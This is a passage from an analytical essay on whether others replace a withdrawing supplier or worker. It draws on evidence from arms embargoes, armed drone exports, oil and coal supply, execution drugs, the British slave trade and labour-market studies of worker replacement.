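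In earlier research, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010) looked for signs of illegal sales in the share prices of arms manufacturers, using events in eight countries under UN embargo between 1990 and 2005. They reasoned that worse fighting, by prolonging the embargo, should lower the share price of a firm waiting to resume legal sales but raise that of a firm secretly selling. They detected illegal trades but could not tell from share prices how many weapons arrived.

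Some suppliers violate embargoes openly. Moore (2010) records that Russia and the United Kingdom supplied missiles and combat aircraft engines to embargoed forces in Yugoslavia, and Schulze and colleagues (2017) found that UN embargoes did not make German exports to embargoed countries any less likely during the Cold War. Erickson (2013), however, found that exporters often comply even when they face no material punishment. Bove and Böhmelt cite Brzoska (2008), among others, for the view that embargoes fail partly because of poor design and weak enforcement. If so, some of the replacement arms come from sellers who promised to withdraw and did not.

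All evidence from embargoes is also limited because governments choose when to impose them. Perlo-Freeman found no clear case since 2000 in which a major exporter halted sales because a war had broken out. Where exporters did hold back, the buyers were mostly smaller, poorer countries that would not have bought much anyway. The United States rarely blocks a sale. *Power, Profit, or Prudence?* (Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey 2020) reports that by 2020 the executive branch had notified Congress of 1,970 arms sales since 1976. Congress had voted to stop sales on only one occasion, over Saudi Arabia in 2019, and President Trump vetoed that attempt. The substitution claim comes up most often in debates about rich customers such as Saudi Arabia, but there are few recorded cases of suppliers actually withdrawing from such customers.

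After the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021, Russia, China and Singapore continued to supply weapons, as did India and Thailand on a smaller scale. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had also supplied Myanmar in the five years before the coup, but Mehrl notes that neither the UN investigator nor the main database of arms transfers has reported deliveries from them since. Russia and China may simply have gone on selling what they would have sold anyway, so their sales don't establish that they replaced what the other four stopped sending.

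### Armed drones

The best evidence for the substitution claim comes from American restraint in exporting armed drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement created in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Under it, the United States largely avoids exporting systems that can carry more than 500 kg over 300 km. The agreement also covered drones, which were then used mainly as targets in missile tests or for short surveillance flights. Decades later, it restricted exports of the Predator and the Reaper, the armed drones the United States used in Afghanistan. China is not a member and says the drones it exports fall just below the limits.

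Before 2011, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, as Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, report. Eleven of the 18 bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to only one country in that period, France. Turkey then overtook China. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list that the campaign group updated in November 2026, counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. ("MALE" stands for medium altitude, long endurance, and excludes the small one-way attack drones now common in Ukraine.)

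Rivals' total sales don't show the substitution rate, though they may at first suggest full substitution or more. The rate depends on how many of these drones replaced American ones that the buyers would otherwise have had.

Some buyers clearly do find another supplier. The Economist's *Predator pricing* notes that China sold armed drones to Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all American security partners. All five obtained their first ones in 2015 or 2016. Justin Bronk, quoted in RUSI's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019), said that China had stepped into a gap left by American refusals, offering less capable drones to almost any state. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Jordan had tried several times to buy American drones before it turned to China.

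What happened next varied a good deal, even among countries that wanted American drones:

| Buyer | American decision | What the buyer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Rebuffed several requests | Bought six Chinese CH-4Bs in 2016 | Disliked their performance and put them up for sale |
| United Arab Emirates | Refused armed Predators; approved Reapers in 2020, then paused the sale in 2021 | Bought Chinese Wing Loongs, then 20 Turkish TB2s by September 2022 | Uses its drones extensively, but still presses for Reapers |
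| India | Approved a sale of 31 drones only in 2024 | Tried to develop its own, and gave up in January 2024 | Still has no armed drones of this class; expects the American ones in 2029 |

The Emirates came close to fully replacing the American drones in number. Turkey delivered its 20 drones within two years of the American pause, and China had already supplied others. Jordan found a replacement just as easily, but it was a poor one. India found none, although American refusals explain only part of its wait, because by 2020 the United States was urging it to buy.

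Iraq also had trouble with its Chinese drones. It received at least four CH-4s in 2015, but crashes and maintenance problems had left only one in working order by 2019, according to a US military report cited by Drone Wars UK. A count of drones delivered would therefore overstate what Iraq gained. Even so, Iraq later bought the newer Chinese CH-5 instead of returning to the United States or giving up armed drones. The CH-5 appeared at an Iraqi base in January 2026.

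Much of the remaining demand would probably not have gone to American firms under any likely policy. By the end of 2017, Pakistan had received 25% of Chinese drone sales, Egypt 23% and Myanmar 13%, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in The Washington Times. The United States seems very unlikely to arm Myanmar's generals, however loose its rules on drones. China would presumably have sold to them anyway, so those sales do not replace American ones.

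Price excludes more buyers. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six Turkish TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft. Canada's contract for 11 American SkyGuardians, with ground stations, support equipment and initial weapons, comes to about $164 million per aircraft. The SkyGuardian is much more capable and the packages differ, but a tenfold price difference matters to countries such as Togo, Burkina Faso and Djibouti, which all bought the TB2. Few such countries would probably have bought the Reaper even if the United States had been willing to sell it.

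American exports since the rules began to loosen support the same conclusion. In July 2020 the Trump administration reclassified drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, which made the Predator and Reaper easier to export. Nearly all the recent buyers of large American drones on the Drone Wars UK list are NATO members, with India and Taiwan as the main exceptions. This is only a weak test of what open sales would have achieved, because the Biden administration kept restricting exports to the Gulf. Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense* reports that a further change in September 2025 put long-range drones under the same rules as fighter aircraft. Buyers who order under the new rules may wait years for delivery.

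Overall demand was also rising quickly. In *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*, Sanders, Butchart and colleagues count 736 military drones and loitering munitions transferred between countries in 2001–2010, and 1,734 in 2011–2020. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper and would gain from looser rules, funded the study. American exports also grew, mainly to trusted allies. Chinese and Turkish firms were therefore selling largely to new customers in a growing market, as well as to buyers the United States had turned away.

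American restraint may still have slowed the spread of armed drones. The United States first used them in Afghanistan in 2001, and for about ten years afterwards almost no one else had them. Some of that delay may be due to the American refusal to sell, which was effective as long as China had nothing comparable to offer. Low demand may explain the rest. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that a country's political system made no significant difference until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain them, which the paper attributes to China's entry into the market.

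This shift in who owns drones may be worse than the rise in numbers. Nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies when they acquired their first armed drones. American rules from 2015 required buyers to obey international law and not to use drones for unlawful force against their own people, and the United States could cut off spare parts to buyers that broke these rules. China imposes fewer conditions. If the American conditions restrain buyers, a Chinese drone in place of an American one could cause more harm, and the substitution rate measured in harm could exceed 1. But Thrall and colleagues found no evidence that the required risk assessments influenced which countries could buy major American weapons after 2001, which is a reason to doubt that American scrutiny is so strict.

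### Can a dominant seller hold back the market?

Caverley (2017) argues in *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons* that the largest seller can restrain the arms trade while continuing to sell, by using its power over the market.

When Caverley wrote, the United States supplied about a third of the world's arms exports. Together with Britain, France and Germany, it supplied about half. A seller in that position can profit by limiting supply, and Caverley argues that the United States takes part of this profit as political influence. Buyers accept inspections, agree not to pass weapons on and join a relationship in which they need Washington more than it needs them. American firms also have a large customer at home in the Pentagon, which spent about $100 billion on weapons in 2014, more than Russia's entire military budget. Swedish manufacturers have to export to survive,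 so Sweden finds it harder to turn customers away.

Caverley told the Carnegie Council that competition spreads weapons by making them cheaper and better. In his view, even if the United States cared nothing for human rights, it would slow the trade by behaving like a monopolist, keeping prices high and competitors out. It could also give smaller exporters a reason to cooperate by buying from them. If it bought 80% of a Norwegian firm's missiles, for example, Norway would have little interest in defying it over sales of the rest. The United States can also sometimes forbid a replacement sale. In 2015 it stopped South Korea from selling Uzbekistan the T-50, a jet that contains American technology.

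He concedes that refusals fail with large customers. While the Obama administration was being more selective in the Middle East, American sales agreements there fell by 37% over about five years. Agreements with France, Germany, Italy and Britain tripled, and those with Russia quadrupled. We can't calculate a substitution rate from these changes without the starting amounts. If, for example, American agreements fell from $100 billion to $63 billion while European ones rose from $10 billion to $30 billion and Russian ones from $5 billion to $20 billion, the others gained $35 billion, almost as much as the United States lost. If the others started at half those levels, they gained less than half of the American loss. Both calculations also assume that their sales would not have grown anyway, which is doubtful in a region that was buying more and more weapons.

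Caverley recommends that the United States refuse sales more freely to small customers, such as Nigeria and Thailand, even if others sell to them, because such countries cannot shape the world market. This reasoning is sound for the global arms trade, but a replacement sale too small to affect the market can still matter a great deal to the people the weapons are used against. Nigeria acquired armed drones from China and later from Turkey. Its armed forces confirmed a drone strike in January 2023 that killed 39 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch.

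American dominance of the arms trade as a whole did not erode in the years after Caverley wrote, though the usual reply to him is that it is eroding. The American share of exports was 36% in 2018, according to Thrall and colleagues, and 40% by the 2023 count that Stohl and colleagues cite, more than the next four exporters combined. American dominance has eroded in particular products, above all drones, a market the United States mostly stayed out of. The Israeli analyst Tal Inbar blamed the rise of Chinese strike drones on American self-restraint. Caverley called the remark "a bit cute", since Israel had itself become the leading drone exporter largely thanks to that restraint.

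On either account, the drone market is a poor example of the strategy Caverley recommends. A monopolist keeps competitors out by serving enough of the market that they struggle to get started. The United States refused nearly everyone, which left China, Israel and Turkey with customers, income and combat experience. The difficulty of switching suppliers now protects these replacements. The Turkish drone maker Baykar has trained crews in many countries, announced a maintenance centre in Morocco and agreed to produce drones in Saudi Arabia. An American firm that wants those customers under the looser rules of 2025 will have to persuade them to give up a working system, just as a Russian firm would have had to persuade Turkey to give up the F-16.

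## Firms and countries that left other contested trades

Most central estimates put the substitution rate for oil at only about one half, although oil is where full substitution should be most likely. An oil refinery can change suppliers far more easily than an air force can. Some refineries suit only certain grades of crude, but oil sells at a world price, so a buyer who loses one source can bid for another.

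### How much withheld oil others replace

The accuracy of any such estimate depends on the elasticities used. Prest and colleagues, whose long-run averages gave the 56% mentioned earlier, took theirs from 21 studies of demand and nine of supply. The averages were 0.33 for demand and 0.42 for supply, but individual estimates varied widely. Combining the highest demand estimate they used (0.53) with the lowest supply estimate (0.25) gives a substitution rate of 32%. Combining the lowest demand estimate (0.12) with the highest supply estimate (0.55) gives 82%. They also discarded three demand estimates as implausible. With average supply, two of these would have put the rate at about 90% and the third at 26%. To allow for the spread, they drew a supply and a demand estimate at random 10,000 times and calculated the rate for each pair. The average was 57%.

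Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil and consumes less than 0.3%. Its politicians have set ambitious targets for the emissions of Norwegian drivers and factories, but burning the oil and gas it produces releases about ten times as much carbon dioxide. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) asked what would happen if Norway left some of its oil in the ground. They assumed elasticities of 0.5 for both demand and supply outside OPEC, the cartel of large exporters, and modelled OPEC as a dominant producer that sets its output to maximise its income. Under these assumptions, other producers would replace 55% of the missing oil, or 51% if OPEC behaved like any other competitor.

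A third estimate concerns a proposal by members of the US Congress to end new and renewed leases for fossil fuel extraction on federal land and in federal waters. *Opening public lands and waters to fossil fuel extraction could have major climate consequences* (Stockholm Environment Institute, 2018) estimates that each barrel of oil left undeveloped would lower world consumption by about half a barrel. It estimates that the whole policy, which also covered coal and gas, would cut global emissions by 280 million tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. Friends of the Earth US, which campaigns against drilling, funded the research.

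The similarity of these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three come from models and the Norwegian and American economists drew on some of the same earlier research for their elasticities.

### Why the estimates differ

The price of oil matters a great deal, because it determines how many undeveloped projects are close to being profitable. In Lazarus and Erickson (2014), *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, the two researchers explain that the supply elasticity of 0.13 that Levi disputed applied at about $101 a barrel. At $65 to $75, their supply curve gave about 0.85. With their demand elasticity of 0.2, the implied substitution rate doubles:

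| Case | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Share that others offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone XL, oil at about $101 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 39% |
| Norway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51–55% |
| Oil in general, average of the literature | 0.42 | 0.33 | 56–57% |
| Keystone XL, oil at $65–75 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 81% |

The US State Department thought that the pipeline could substantially increase Canadian oil production if prices were in that lower range, but would otherwise make no difference. Low prices therefore made the pipeline more likely to increase Canadian production, but also made other producers more likely to offset the increase.

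OPEC is harder to deal with, because its members may respond to a withdrawal for political as well as commercial reasons. Fæhn and colleagues repeated their calculation under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the rest of the market | Net fall in global emissions per 100 tonnes of carbon that Norway withholds |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its income (main case) | 35 tonnes |
| OPEC behaves like other producers | 38 tonnes |
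| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 49 tonnes |
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | Less than 1 tonne |
| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 20 tonnes |
| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 53 tonnes |

Full substitution is therefore possible in theory, but it requires a producer with enough spare capacity to hold the price at a chosen level and the will to do so for as long as the withdrawal lasts. Levi argued that Saudi Arabia might behave somewhat like this. If it did so perfectly, however, changes in supply or demand would not move the price of oil, and the price moves a good deal. Partial price management by OPEC is much more plausible, and would put the substitution rate somewhere above the central estimates.

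Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Prest and colleagues estimate that withholding an average barrel prevents about 43% of its emissions, compared with 35% in the main Norwegian case, although the share of oil replaced is almost the same. Most of the gap arises because Fæhn and colleagues count the coal and gas that some buyers burn instead when oil becomes more expensive, which they estimate cancels another 9% of the saving. Prest and colleagues leave this out because, they argue, drivers have had few alternatives to oil. They expect electric cars to provide one and increase the saving, because a car charged on the American grid emits only about a quarter as much per mile as one that burns oil.

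The stage at which a producer withdraws also matters. Most oil from US federal leases comes from large offshore fields, where platforms, once built, keep pumping almost regardless of the oil price. A government can prevent decades of production by refusing the lease, but once the platform is built, it may have to pay the owner to stop. Output from rivals' existing platforms responds just as little to price, so much of the replacement oil has to come from new projects, which take time.

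Other countries' policies can change the rate too. If they restrict their own production at the same time, there is less capacity to replace the lost supply. In an earlier analysis, the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that ending federal leases would avoid up to 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if fossil fuel supplies were shrinking and cheap renewables were widely available. Lazarus commented that the benefits are greatest when all countries act on both supply and demand.

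### Dirtier replacements, and whether withdrawal is worth the cost

Defenders of a relatively clean producer can argue that its replacement would do more harm. Norwegian oil is a good test because extracting it causes much less pollution than extracting most other oil. Fæhn and colleagues estimate that extracting a further thousand tonnes emits 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in Norway, 76 in OPEC countries and 300 elsewhere. Burning the oil releases about 3,070 tonnes wherever it came from. When Norway produces less, the dirtier extraction abroad therefore cancels only about 4% of the saving, and the extraction emissions Norway avoids make up for almost 3%.

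By contrast, withdrawing dirty oil cuts emissions more when cleaner oil replaces it. If other producers replace 57% of a barrel from the Canadian oil sands (650 kg of emissions) with average oil (520 kg), they add back about 300 kg, so emissions fall by 350 kg. The replacement rate would have to reach 125% to cancel the benefit. If the replacement comes from other oil-sands fields, emissions fall by 280 kg. European oil averages 480 kg, so replacing 92% of it with average oil would cancel the benefit of withdrawing it. A defender of European production would therefore need to show a replacement rate much higher than the central estimates, but not full replacement.

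Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with different kinds of oil, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them. This is poor evidence against full substitution, because none of the elasticities they used allowed a substitution rate above 82%. The simulations do test whether dirtier replacement oil could outweigh the barrels saved, and it rarely did. The exceptions mostly required an unlikely exchange, such as oil-sands crude replacing light oil.

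Natural gas could be such an exception. Fæhn and colleagues left it out of their proposed cuts because they could not tell whether global emissions would fall or rise, since some customers who lost Norwegian gas might burn coal instead.

Withdrawal can be cost-effective even when the substitution rate is high. Cutting Norwegian oil consumption by the equivalent of one tonne of carbon dioxide reduces global emissions by 0.68 tonnes in the main case, about twice as much as withholding the same amount of oil. Yet Fæhn and colleagues calculate that the cheapest way for Norway to cut global emissions by 5 million tonnes would be to get two thirds of the reduction from its oil fields. Ageing fields earn little on each barrel, so closing them early costs less than getting Norwegians to drive less or change their cars. Relying only on cuts in consumption would more than double the cost. This result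 depends on the substitution rate. The oil fields' share falls to a quarter if supply is twice as elastic as demand, and to zero if OPEC fixes the price.

Some of the cheapest cuts in that calculation come from fields that were losing money, so their owners already had a reason to close them. This is a problem for a proposal to buy oil wells, retire them and sell the avoided emissions as carbon credits. Owners have a strong incentive to offer wells they were about to close, and the buyer cannot easily identify those wells.

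In 2012 the economist Bård Harstad suggested that a group of countries could prevent replacement by buying the foreign deposits that others would open if the price rose, and leaving them untouched. Fæhn and colleagues consider the idea promising but expect practical problems, since owners know more about their deposits than buyers do and the two sides may fail to agree on a price or a contract.

### What the courts rejected

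When the US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, it assumed that other mines would supply the same amount of coal if it refused. The leases held about two billion tons and would extend the lives of two mines that produced almost a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau accepted that burning the leased coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equivalent to 6% of American emissions in 2008, but concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference.

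Environmental groups sued, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit sided with them on this point in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The judges found that the Bureau had offered no evidence that other mines could easily make up a shortfall of 230 million tons a year, or do so at a similar price. In its own decisions, the Bureau had even said that Powder River coal had been winning customers because it was cheap, and that the replacement would probably cost more. A higher price gives power companies a reason to use less coal.

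The Bureau's main source of forecasts also contradicted it. In a government scenario in which coal cost 52% more than expected in 2030, Americans used 16% less of it, which implies a demand elasticity of roughly 0.3. With that elasticity, the formula for small withdrawals gives a substitution rate of 90% only if the supply elasticity is 2.7, several times any of the averages for oil. This estimate is rough because 230 million tons is not a small withdrawal, but it shows how strong the Bureau's undefended assumption was. The judges called the assumption "irrational" because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand, and held that it could not have been upheld even with better evidence.

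Wyoming's lawyers made a better argument, that the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the Powder River Basin, where it was just as cheap to mine. If neighbouring mines had enough accessible coal and room to expand, supply would be very elastic and the rate could approach 1. The court gave this no weight because the Bureau had never relied on it and had mentioned only mines outside the basin. The judges did not estimate a rate themselves or require the Bureau to use an economic model. They told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the four leases in force, and mining had already begun on three of them.

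An Australian judge rejected a similar defence of a proposed open-cut mine at Rocky Hill, in the Gloucester Valley of New South Wales. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Preston of the state's Land and Environment Court refused consent for the project. *Wrong place, wrong time* (Floro and Brown, 2019) explains his two sets of reasons: the mine was in the wrong place because of its effects on the landscape and the local community, and it came at the wrong time because of its contribution to climate change. The substitution claim bears only on the second set, because coal from another mine might add the same carbon dioxide to the air but would not affect the Gloucester Valley's landscape or community.

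Both cases were about what a decision-maker may assume, not what the coal market would have done. In practice, they put the burden of proof on whoever claims full substitution. An official who had given a reasoned estimate of 80% or 90% substitution for the Wyoming leases would have been in a much stronger position than one who assumed 100%.

### Banks and shops

When a bank stops lending to coal companies, there are two substitution rates, one for loans and one for coal. Suppose a mining company borrows $500 million, and banks that provided $200 million of it leave. If other banks lend the full $200 million on the same terms, the rate for loans is 1 and the company digs as before. If they lend only $120 million, the rate for loans is 0.6, but that doesn't determine the rate for coal. The company might abandon a new mine, in which case competitors may dig some of the missing coal. It might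 also pay for the mine out of its profits, or sell it to a richer firm that needs no loan.

Customers should find it much harder to replace their banks when many banks leave together. When regulators press a few banks to drop a lawful but unpopular customer, such as a payday lender, the customer can move to a bank that the regulators have not approached. A coal company that needs several hundred million dollars will find it harder to switch if many of the large banks able to arrange such a loan have adopted the same policy. Small loans to shops and lenders are also easier to replace than finance for a mine or power station, which ties up a lot of money for many years. A finding that borrowers easily replaced their banks in the first situation would therefore not contradict a finding that they struggled in the second.

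Shops are even easier to replace. When the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014, its customers could buy the same cigarettes at a petrol station or supermarket, often on the same street. Manufacturers were still supplying them, and other shops could serve a few more smokers without a new factory or more staff. Any lasting reduction in smoking had to come from people for whom convenience mattered, such as someone trying to give up who no longer saw cigarettes when collecting a prescription.

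Measuring this reduction requires comparing the total cigarette purchases of households that used to buy at CVS with those of similar households that bought elsewhere. The chain's own lost sales are not enough, since most of them may have moved to other shops. Even a small difference between the households could matter more than its size suggests, because a smoker who quits stops buying for years, while going to another shop takes only a few extra minutes.

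### Execution drugs

Drug makers had much more power over their customers when they began refusing to supply drugs for executions in the United States, from about 2011. Few companies made the drugs that the states' procedures required, and many of those companies objected to this use. Executions were also a tiny market, so no manufacturer had much to gain by supplying the drugs and risking its reputation with doctors. The European Union also restricted exports of some of the drugs.

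Prison officials responded mainly by switching drugs. They replaced sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, with pentobarbital, and some states later turned to the sedative midazolam. Others ordered from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs in small batches, and legislators passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. Some states then turned to methods that don't use drugs. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

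States had little success finding other suppliers of the original drugs, but much more success finding other ways to carry out executions. A company that only wanted no part in killing prisoners achieved its aim regardless. One that hoped to prevent executions at best delayed them in the states that found another method, though a delay can matter enormously to a prisoner whose appeal is still open. Some of the replacements may also have been crueller than the original drugs.

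The national number of executions fell in the years after the refusals and later rose again. The refusals don't explain the whole fall, because juries were imposing fewer death sentences than in the 1990s and courts were also halting executions. Some of those court cases concerned the new drugs, so they were partly a consequence of the refusals. A better test would compare states that ran out of drugs with states that still had a supply.

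### Britain's abolition of its slave trade

Britain's abolition of its slave trade is the oldest large test of the substitution claim, and one of the gravest. When Parliament debated abolition, opponents argued that Britain's rivals would take over the trade, carry the same people across the Atlantic and take the profits. Britain and Portugal were then the two largest carriers. Parliament passed the Abolition Act in 1807.

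The opponents were right that others would continue the trade. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders shipped enslaved Africans to Brazil and Cuba in very large numbers for decades afterwards, and the transatlantic trade did not end until the 1860s. But British ships had served two groups of buyers, and Britain's withdrawal affected each differently.

Britain withdrew its ships from the slave trade and also closed its Caribbean colonies to it, so foreign captains could not lawfully take over the sales that British captains had made to planters there. Some smuggling continued, but there was almost no substitution in these colonies. In the earlier formulas, this corresponds to a seller and a group of buyers withdrawing together.

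Buyers in foreign colonies faced no such restriction. In 1806 Parliament had barred British traders from supplying them, but other countries' ships were free to replace the British, so the opponents' prediction was much more plausible here. It is still hard to say how much of the later traffic replaced British voyages, because demand was rising for other reasons. In the 1790s, revolution had destroyed the sugar industry of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which had been the world's leading exporter, and planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded to fill the gap. They would have bought more enslaved people even if Britain had stayed in the trade, just as some buyers of Chinese drones would never have bought American ones.

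Comparing the total trade before and after 1807 is therefore misleading in both directions. Growth in Brazil and Cuba makes replacement look larger than it was. War in Europe and the American ban on slave imports, which took effect in 1808, reduced the trade independently of British abolition and could make abolition look more effective than it was. Britain also used treaties, payments and its navy to stop its replacements, which few firms or countries could do after withdrawing. That campaign eventually helped end the trade, and a country still trading in slaves could hardly have led it.

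## Workers who leave contested jobs and who replaces them

The substitution claim sounds most convincing when an individual employee makes it. Britain could send warships after the traders who took over its business, but an engineer who resigns from an arms maker has no such power over a successor, and the firm may advertise the post the same week. Employers do fill most of the posts people leave, but replacement takes longer and costs more than the claim implies, and the successor may do the job differently.

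### What it costs to replace someone

Ordinary resignations are poor evidence about replacement, because people often leave firms that are in trouble, and a shrinking firm may not want to replace them. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied unexpected deaths instead. They found about 34,000 suitable cases in German social security records from 1980 to 2007, all in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They excluded anyone who had reached 65, or who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They then matched each worker who died with a living one of the same age, sex and level of education, with similar pay, at another firm of the same size. Pay and staffing had followed the same course in both groups of firms before the deaths, so the later differences are probably due to the deaths.

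The records give each firm's workforce on 1 July. By the first 1 July after the death, on average about six months later, the firm had lost 0.87 of a worker. The figure is below one because some of the workers who died would have changed jobs by then anyway. But the firm was only 0.34 of a worker smaller than its match, so it had made up about 60% of the loss. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was too small to distinguish from zero. The substitution rate, measured by one firm's headcount, was therefore about 0.6 after half a year and close to 1 after two or three years.

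The firms also paid their remaining staff more. In the first year, full-time colleagues earned €187 (about 0.7%) more than they otherwise would have and were 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay. Over five years the extra pay came to €4,241 per firm, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings.

In a frictionless labour market, a firm would immediately hire an equally good worker at the going wage, and each of its other employees would be worth exactly as much to it as before. If it pays more to keep them, outsiders must be a poor or expensive substitute. Fewer colleagues left, whereas more should have left if wages had risen because they wanted more money to stay in an unhappy workplace. Overtime is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Jäger and colleagues allow for it in one version of their calculations, only €87 of the €187 is higher pay for the same hours.

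Surveys of employers usually put the cost of recruiting and training a replacement at about one month's pay. Jäger and colleagues estimate it at 65% to 278% of a year's salary; the lowest figure comes from the version that allows for overtime. Their estimate includes costs that a personnel department would not list, such as raises to keep other people from leaving and the time a newcomer needs to learn what colleagues know but can't easily explain. The evidence that replacement is expensive is much firmer than any particular figure, because the estimate depends heavily on the economic model behind it. One set of assumptions produced a cost of 440% of salary, together with an absurd market wage of minus €63,000.

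Specialised skills should make replacement harder, and some of the results are consistent with this. Colleagues in the same broad occupation as the dead worker gained €224 in the first year, compared with about €152 for those in other occupations. When a manager died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less afterwards, though this estimate is imprecise. They may have been less productive without the manager.

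Workers may be harder to replace in thin labour markets, where few people nearby do the same job, but this is less certain than it once seemed. In an earlier version of their study, Jäger and Heining (2022) concluded that replacement costs are larger in thin markets and when skills are specialised. In the 2024 revision, colleagues in the same occupation gained €187 in thin markets and €122 in thick ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. Replacement costs in the model are still roughly twice as high in thin markets as in thick ones. The raises were no smaller where local unemployment was high, which ought to make a successor easy to find.

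Unlike a worker who dies, one who resigns on principle usually gives the employer some notice, which speeds up replacement, but can also explain the decision and may lead others to leave too. The firms in the study had only about 14 employees on average, and most of the workers who died were men with an apprenticeship. A large arms manufacturer can move someone from another team while it looks for a successor, but it may also depend on skills that few people have.

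### When the post is filled but the work is worse

Headcount doesn't measure how well a replacement does the job. Strikes are a useful test of this because an employer may replace much of its workforce at once, and the quality of the replacements' work then affects its customers or patients.

In July 1994, workers at Firestone's tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike after the company demanded 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, and lower pay for new recruits. Firestone hired replacements at 30% below the union rate and ran the plant around the clock. By May 1995 it had fully replaced the strikers in number, with 1,048 replacement workers and 371 permanent ones, compared with 1,209 members of the local union.

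*Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) found that, four years after production, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim for damage or injury as tyres from two other Firestone plants. Decatur's tyres had sometimes been worse in calmer years too. After adjusting for that and for the tyres' age and type, Krueger and Mas found that the dispute multiplied claims by about 4.4. The dispute-era tyres also burst sooner in Firestone's own high-speed tests, where heat, load and air pressure were the same for every tyre. Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects killed more than 40 people.

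The timing of the defects does not fit the obvious explanation, the replacements' inexperience, although a retired Decatur worker said that it took two years to become a good tyre builder. Complaints were relatively rare for tyres made in late 1994 and early 1995, when the plant relied heavily on replacements. They were common for tyres made in early 1994, before the strike, when the company was demanding concessions from its experienced staff. They peaked for tyres made in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. Krueger and Mas suspect that the conflict did more damage than the newcomers' lack of skill. A former president of the union local disputes the timing, saying that most strikers returned only later. The evidence also comes from a single plant, which attracted attention because its tyres failed.

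Nurses' strikes provide more cases. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, found that patients admitted to New York hospitals during a nurses' strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to need readmission within 30 days. The working paper, Gruber and Kleiner (2010), had slightly higher overall figures and separated the strikes in which hospitals reportedly hired replacement nurses from the rest:

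| Strikes | Admissions during the strike | Increase in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with replacement nurses | No noticeable fall | 0.31 percentage points, from 1.8% |
| 37 with no report of replacements | Fell by more than 55% | 0.35 percentage points, from 1.9% |

Hospitals that hired replacement nurses treated as many patients as usual, so the substitution rate for admissions was close to 1. But mortality rose almost as much as in hospitals without replacements. The patients did not appear sicker than usual, and those in hospitals with replacements had about as many procedures as before. However, 13 strikes is a small sample, and the hospitals chose whether to hire replacements. Half of the strikes ended within 19 days, which gave replacements little time to learn the hospital's routines. A permanent successor would have had longer and might have done better. After a 17-day strike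 on Long Island, the hospital's spokeswoman admitted that replacements were not the same as people who had worked there for years.

The effect of a less able replacement depends on what the departing employee did. Nobody benefits when a less able nurse takes over, but a less able weapons designer may do less harm. For this reason, Bob, in the Online Ethics Center's teaching case, suggested taking the pesticide job and doing it badly. A chemical weapons laboratory that replaces its best chemist with a mediocre one will probably make slower progress. But if the departing employee kept the storage tanks from leaking, a less able successor makes the laboratory more dangerous to its neighbours.

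### Higher pay for work that people consider immoral

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that opera singers were paid so well because the public looked down on their profession, which kept competitors away. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) applies the same idea to industries such as tobacco and weapons. It notes that the tobacco companies British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have told shareholders that their image makes it hard to recruit.

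To measure the effect on wages, the researchers asked people in Switzerland how moral or immoral they considered various industries, and compared the answers with hourly pay in the national labour force survey. Across the industries they had chosen themselves, pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. Worried that they might have unconsciously picked industries that suited their theory, they asked assistants who did not know the research question to choose another set. In that set, the premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broadly representative sample.

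These figures adjust for workers' age, sex and experience, whether they managed others, and the size of the industry. They may still reflect factors unrelated to morality. Lenders and arms manufacturers, for example, may pay well simply because they are profitable.

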